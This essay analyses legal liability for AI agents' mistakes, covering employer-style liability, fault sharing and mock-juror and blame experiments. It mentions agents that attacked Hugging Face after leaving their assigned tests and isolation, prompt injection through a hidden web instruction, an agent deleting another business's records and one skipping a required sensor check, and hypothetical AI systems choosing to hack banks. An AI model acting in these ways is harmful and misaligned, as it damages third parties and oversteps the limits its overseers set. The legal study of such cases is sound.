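Treating AI agents like employees is attractive because the company that profits from an agent's work would bear the cost of its mistakes, and the victim would not have to find the engineer or manager behind each one. A company would also have a single share of the fault, however many agents it used. A British Columbia tribunal came close to this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case in which it held the airline liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the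 chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The first difficulty is that an agent has no fault of its own for the company to take on. A court could instead ask whether the same act would have been negligent if a person had done it. That test works for an error like misreading an invoice, but it works badly for tasks that no person could perform or errors that no person would make, such as a car repeatedly switching between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a bicycle and as something else. In those cases a court would need a standard written for machines, like the "proper response" in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

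It is also unclear who the employer is. The deployer chooses an agent's tasks, tools and permissions, while the developer controls the model and may change it overnight. Courts face a similar question when one company lends a worker to another, and they usually ask who controlled the work that went wrong. For most agents, that points to the deployer. A deployer that has paid the victim should be able to recover from the developer if the error came from the model, which is the kind of division Colorado's law addresses.

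Of the rules on employer liability, the scope-of-employment limit fits AI agents worst. An employer is excused when an employee goes on a frolic, because the employee was pursuing private ends that the employer could do little about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had gone far outside their assigned tests. If OpenAI had been their employer, it might have argued that they were on a frolic, but isolating them was supposed to prevent exactly that kind of departure. Because an agent has no private life outside its work, what it does with the access its deployer gave it should count as the deployer's act, unless a thief has taken complete control of it.

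Fault is harder to assign when an outsider causes the agent's behavior by hiding an instruction on a web page. The closest comparison is an employee tricked by a fraudster. The employee is still acting within the scope of the job, and the employer is liable if a careful employee would have seen through the trick. The fraudster also bears a share of the fault, but under several liability, where each party pays only its own share, a victim who can't find the fraudster can't collect that share.

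### Looking for the point of departure

Two proposals from 2026 aim to give courts a more systematic way to divide fault. One, *Acting with AI*, would have courts look for the point where an interaction between a person and an AI system left the authorized task. This resembles the test for a frolic, but it examines the person and the system together, so the departure may be the user's, the system's or joint.

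*Benavides* is a good test because the interaction left the authorized task at least three times. McGee used Autosteer on a county road, against the manual, then overrode the speed limit, and then stopped watching. If the first departure determines fault, Tesla bears a large share, because its software permitted what its manual discouraged. If the last one does, the fault is nearly all McGee's. Choosing between the earliest and latest departure is the same as choosing between the two definitions of a decisive error in a log.

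The approach also helps little when no one acts outside the assigned task. The dosing agent in the overdose case was doing the task its company had authorized, but did it wrong. Open-ended instructions cause a similar problem. If a user tells an agent to "sort out the heating", almost anything it does to the heating is arguably authorized.

*Operational Agency* proposes using an AI system's observable characteristics as evidence of how culpable its developers, deployers and users are. It treats the goals the system pursues as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of the care that went into it. The proposal connects these parties in a causal graph and does not make the system a legal person.

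For the Model S, such an inquiry would focus on the car's failure to sound an alarm after it detected a pedestrian, and on McGee's ability to clear strikeouts by shifting into Park. Both facts are better evidence of Tesla's decisions than the final seconds of the drive are. But the software's detection of a pedestrian does not show that anyone at Tesla foresaw this crash, although a history of similar failures might. A causal graph also identifies only who contributed to a crash, not how much each party contributed.

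The two proposals are most useful in sequence. A court could first use *Operational Agency* to establish what each company built into its system, then use *Acting with AI* to ask whether the user had the system do something it was not meant to do.

### Two agents, a careless user and a fire

Suppose a homeowner uses company A's household agent, which can send requests to company B's heating agent to start her gas heater. The heater's sensor reports a fault. A's agent misreads the report as a notice that the repair is complete and requests a restart. B's agent has instructions to check the sensor directly before any restart, but skips this step. The homeowner receives a message giving her ten minutes to cancel, but dismisses it without reading it. The heater starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage to the house next door.

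A court assigns 30% of the fault to A, 50% to B and 20% to the homeowner. B is bankrupt, and the homeowner can pay her share.

| Law | Most the neighbor can collect from A | Neighbor's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| California | $100,000 | $0 |
| EU Directive, if A's agent is defective | $100,000 | $0 |

California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as repair costs, and several liability to pain and suffering. In both California and the EU, A can try to recover $20,000 from the homeowner, but A's claim against B is worthless.

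If the fire had damaged the homeowner's own house instead, her carelessness would reduce what she could recover. In Florida she would collect $30,000 from A and bear the other $70,000. In California she would collect $80,000. A European court that reduced her compensation by the same 20% would also award her $80,000.

The arithmetic is easier than proving that A and B are legally responsible for the agents' mistakes, which the neighbor would have to do first in an American negligence case. The neighbor could avoid that issue by suing over a defective product, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but did not decide that all software is a product.

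Even in Europe, where software is a product, one misreading does not prove a defect. A's agent may read sensor reports correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, more often than any homeowner would. Under the Directive, a product must be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and no court has yet decided whether they are entitled to expect an agent never to make a mistake that can burn down a house. If the misreading came from a third company's model, that company may also be liable, and the shares of liability have to be worked out again.

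B would argue that its agent was entitled to assume that A's agent had read the sensor properly. Courts have spent a century deciding when one driver may rely on another, but have hardly begun to do so for software. The instruction to check the sensor counts heavily against B. Without it, a court would have to decide whether the law required the check.

It is also unclear how a phone message should affect the homeowner's share of fault. If ten minutes' notice makes her 20% responsible, companies have a reason to send messages about everything, even when users are likely to be asleep. A court could reasonably ask whether the user had a real opportunity to act on an unread notification, as it would if a car asked its driver to take over too late.

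If the two agents had sent $100,000 of the homeowner's savings to a fraudster instead of starting a fire, most of the law in this example would no longer apply. The Directive wouldn't cover the loss, American tort law often doesn't compensate purely financial harm between parties to a contract, and the terms she accepted when she installed A's agent might limit what A owes her to the price of the subscription.

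## How people assign fault when an AI system is involved

Jurors have no formula for turning the facts of a case into percentages, so fault shares depend on how ordinary people judge fault. The *Benavides* jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, but one verdict can't show how jurors generally treat AI systems. Researchers have therefore asked people to read about accidents and assign blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, came closest to trial conditions by using mock jurors.

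### Four accidents and 199 mock jurors

Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They first taught the participants simplified tests for breach, cause in fact and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four accidents, giving 398 records. In every accident, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it.

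| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and posted the recordings. A scammer used one to get money from her husband, who didn't phone her to check. |
| Weight-loss plan | A man gave a friend a safe diet plan from an AI system and added his own advice to fast. The friend ignored the plan's warning about kidney conditions, fasted and damaged his kidneys. |
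| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system without asking. The company trained the system on it, and other users retrieved long excerpts. |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted a neighbor's business records from their shared server, which the neighbor had neither labeled nor backed up. |

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed comprehension checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault at least once. The system received some fault in 40% of the manuscript records and 37% of the data loss records. In the kidnapping and diet scenarios, where no evidence connected the company's product to the harm, the figures were 16% and 10%.

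Participants gave varied reasons for how they assigned fault. One assigned the system 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. Another assigned it 35%, noting that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. Participants who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were barely more likely to blame this system, with correlations of about 0.1.

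People were better at ranking the parties by fault than at choosing percentages. Participants had also said whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When two parties had both caused the harm but more of the other two factors applied to one of them, participants gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When the same factors applied to both, the two shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares at random would have given 58% and 27%, respectively. A jury's view of who was more careless therefore deserves more confidence than its choice between 45% and 55%, although in many states the whole claim depends on that choice.

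### Where the AI system's share goes

In the second phase, the researchers told participants that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the other three parties. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the system to the victim or the user rather than to the deployer.

Three participants had each assigned 10% of the fault over the manuscript to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the system and 15% to the system. Their second answers would have very different consequences for the author's $100,000 loss. The last two columns assume several liability.

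| Second answer (author / deployer / editor) | Author collects if both can pay | Author collects if the editor can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant moved all 15 points to the deployer. An absolute measure counts any points not moved to the deployer as leakage, so the second participant leaked 8 points and the third leaked 25. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 records (73%) in which participants had blamed the system. The leaked points went to the victim alone in 23 records, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17.

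The proportional measure treats rescaling as neutral. Dividing the three original shares by 85% gives about 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2, which is the second participant's answer after rounding, so that participant leaked nothing. The third still gave the author and the editor about 17 points more than rescaling would. By this measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (The other two had given the system 100%, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

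The right measure depends on whether the law should treat the AI system more like an employee or more like a wrongdoer who can't pay. In the first case, its deployer should take on its whole share, and the relevant figure is 73%. In the second, the relevant figure is 27%, because American courts and statutes that reallocate the missing share usually do so in proportion to fault. Participants disagreed. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The second participant in the table thought that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

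The 73% figure probably overstates the problem. The paper's percentages imply that 25 of the 97 records concern the kidnapping or the diet, where the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm and had no obvious reason to take on anyone's fault. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing that the system could bear no fault, so some of the changes may simply be second thoughts.

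Even proportional rescaling can harm a victim. Suppose a juror assigns 45% of the fault to the victim, 25% to the deployer, 15% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Removing the AI system's share and rescaling the rest raises the victim's share to 53%. In a state that bars recovery at 50%, the victim then loses a $55,000 award, although the juror's opinion of the victim has not changed.

One remedy is to leave the AI system on the verdict form and have the judge add its share to the deployer's. Courts already do this with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. The same method would have assigned the manuscript's deployer 55% under all three participants' first answers. It makes sense only where the law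 treats the system's behavior as the deployer's own, and American courts have not generally decided whether it is.

### Telling people what their percentages will cost

In the third phase, the researchers explained how shares of fault determine payments, and an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant would owe. Two thirds of participants, chosen at random, learned a rule with a threshold at which the victim's compensation or a defendant's liability changes abruptly. The rest learned only proportional rules. The researchers wanted to see whether people would adjust their findings to get the victim paid.

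| Rule with a threshold | What the victim needs | Records | Crossed the threshold | Estimated effect in the victim's favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Deployer at 1% or more | 68 | 2 | 0.6 points |
| Contributory negligence | Victim at 0% | 58 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| Bar on recovery at 50% | Victim at 49% or less | 69 | 4 | 4.7 points |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | Deployer at 51% or more | 63 | 3 | 6.8 points |

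Only 10 of the 258 records crossed a threshold, nine of them in the victim's favor. In the comparison group, where participants didn't know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 records crossed one. Across the four rules combined, learning about a threshold increased the proportion of records on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four separate effects was statistically significant. The test of contributory negligence was especially weak because only 14 of its 58 records started with the victim's share between 1% and 20%, the range where a sympathetic juror might be tempted to erase it.

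No participant whose answer crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One cut the author's share of the fault from 20% to 0% after deciding that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the scenario included no such promise. A third lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and repeated the earlier reasons. Others who had explained their first two answers left the third explanation blank.

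These participants may have been hiding their motive, or they may have sincerely found new reasons after seeing the result. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers paid a bonus for the most persuasive explanations, and wanting the victim to be compensated is not a persuasive reason for a finding of fact.

### Real juries near the 50% line

Court data suggest a much larger effect. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 American jury trials from 2001 and 2005, some in states with pure comparative negligence and others in states where a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing. Nearly all the juries in the second group probably knew about that rule.

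| Plaintiff's share of fault | Pure states | States with a bar above 50% | Pure states if only cases above 50% were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| Above 50% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

After adjusting for case type, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue estimated that the bar on recovery makes juries about 21 percentage points less likely to find a plaintiff more than 50% at fault. They conclude that juries manipulate the fault percentages to avoid denying plaintiffs any compensation.

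Part of the gap exists because plaintiffs who expect a share well above 50% have little reason to sue where the bar applies, so fewer of those cases reach a jury. Best and Donohue accept this but argue that it can't explain the surplus at and just below 50%, because lawyers can't predict a percentage that precisely. The last column is a rough test of this, with cases above 50% removed from the pure states until they are as rare there as in the other states. The surplus at exactly 50% then shrinks to two points, but five points remain between 40% and 49%. Some manipulation therefore looks likely, although less than the raw figures suggest.

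The experiment and the court data conflict less than they seem to. Real jurors can know about the bar on recovery before they choose any number, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' participants had already answered twice and saw their previous answers on the screen. Changing a recorded answer is harder than choosing a convenient one at the start. The bars also differed slightly, since a plaintiff who was exactly 50% at fault still recovered damages in the court cases but not in the experiment.

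Random assignment makes it fair to compare how individuals in an online sample react to a short description under different legal rules, but the results can't show how often a real jury would react the same way. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they didn't hear witnesses or lawyers or deliberate. In a real jury, discussion might lead one person to abandon an unusual percentage, or that person might persuade everyone else to accept it.

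### The case for making deployers pay first

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. People often shift blame to users, who usually have less money than deployers, so victims may never collect the users' share of the damages. Under several liability, the third participant's 25/30/45 verdict would leave the author with only the deployer's $30,000 share if the editor is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the author would collect $75,000 from the deployer.

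The paper also argues that jurors are unlikely to blame an innocent company just to make it pay, since so few participants did. Its precedents include the EU Directive on defective products and the laws of Nevada and Oregon, which generally impose several liability but make exceptions for certain kinds of pollution.

The proposal has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. It doesn't correct for jurors who shift some of the system's fault to the victim, so the author above would still be $15,000 worse off than if a juror had assigned the system's whole share to the deployer. It could also make a small developer or deployer pay nearly all of a loss it barely contributed to, which may slow innovation. Nguyen and colleagues think this is justified because it gives developers and deployers stronger reasons to prevent harm and insure against it.

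In one of their own records, a participant who had blamed the kidnapping scam entirely on the fan changed the shares to 10% for the victims, 10% for the deployer and 80% for the fan. That would make a company with no proven role in the scam liable for up to $90,000. The proposal also covers users, so a homeowner with a small share of the fault could owe everything if an AI startup goes bankrupt. A middle course would spread an insolvent party's share over the others, and the author would then collect about $54,500 under the 25/30/45 verdict.

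### More blame for the human or for the machine?

The mock jurors decided who should bear a machine's fault. Other experiments compare how much people blame humans and machines, and their results seem to contradict one another.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) describes cars with a main driver and a standby driver whose job is to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant cases, the main driver stayed on course toward a pedestrian, the standby driver failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The averages below come from the preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine et al., 2018).

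| Main driver | Standby driver | Main driver's rating | Standby driver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine's blame rating fell by 10 to 15 points when the other careless driver was human. When only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian, humans and machines received almost the same blame.

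The gap in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies. It fell to 11 points when 375 people read a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 when the researchers repeated that test on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. A 2.6-point gap is weak support for Awad and Levine's warning that juries could let carmakers off too lightly. The drop is also a reason for caution about every experiment that uses an online convenience sample.

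Later experiments found that people blamed machines more than humans overall for the same mistakes. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) told 198 people in one study and 317 in another about crashes caused by a human or machine driver's mistake. Participants blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was hard. Each car had only one driver, so no careless human could draw blame away from the machine. This can't fully explain the greater blame for machines, because Awad and Levine had also tested cars with a single driver and found practically equal ratings, 75.6 for the machine and 75.7 for the human. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but their data don't show whether this is the reason.

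PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021) describes another experiment, which compared crashes caused by the human with crashes caused by the automation. Participants assigned more blame to the automation and its manufacturer, and wanted more compensation for the automation's victims. The experiment did not test crashes in which both err, where Awad and Levine had found less blame for the machine.

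How people assign fault also depends on whom they can blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people could blame the car's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer or the government. When the car was fully automated, they put little blame on the user and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, however, reports that people blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

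In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who made the harmful decision in scenarios that ended with someone hacking bank accounts for money. Participants rated separately how much the human and the AI system were to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What happens | Human's blame | AI system's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the AI system to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
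| The human asks it for money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI system orders the human to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| It asks the human for money, and the human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed whoever chose to hack, but following orders reduced the blame only for the AI system. An AI system that obeyed an order to hack received a blame score of 47, while a human who obeyed the same order received 87. This fits Awad and Levine's finding that people blame the human more when a human and an AI system are both at fault. A company whose agent chose a harmful method on its own should expect less sympathy than a company whose customer asked for that method.

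Adding a developer that had skipped safety tests lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI system. The two results are compatible because the mock jurors had the opposite task of moving the machine's fault onto people.

### Two AI systems and a missed last chance

Only two of these experiments included more than one AI system. In Awad and Levine's experiment with a car that had two machine drivers, participants gave both drivers almost the same rating. Carro and Lagnado split their AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the model's at 70 and the user's at 28. A different group had rated the user's blame at 50 when there was only one AI system.

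The user's share of the total falls from 40% to 16%, although the user did the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so jurors might not divide fault this way. If they did, describing one product as two agents would shift fault away from a careless user, much as splitting an agent can shift a Shapley value.

The two systems did not belong to different companies in either experiment. There appears to be no study of how people divide fault when one company's agent breaks a rule and another's fails to respond, which is the case courts will need to decide.

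There is better evidence about missed last chances. In Awad and Levine's car scenarios, the standby driver could still have prevented the death. The last clear chance doctrine would put the whole loss on that driver, but participants blamed the two drivers about equally when both were human or both were machines. Across the five studies, the estimated effect of being the last driver ranged from 7 points less blame to 2 points more. This counts against James's suggestion that carelessness in a crisis usually looks worse than carelessness beforehand.

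It is an imperfect test of his idea because the main driver's mistake continued as the car approached the pedestrian, whereas the donkey's owner in *Davies v. Mann* had made his mistake earlier and could no longer prevent the collision. A better experiment would vary how long the responder had to act and whether the rule-breaker could still act.

The mock jurors also judged two victims who had missed a last chance to avoid harm. The husband who didn't phone his wife received close to the 20% that the researchers had expected, while the dieter who ignored the warning received 64%. The husband was panicking about a kidnapping and the dieter knew about his kidney condition, so the difference probably reflects what each could reasonably have done more than who acted last.
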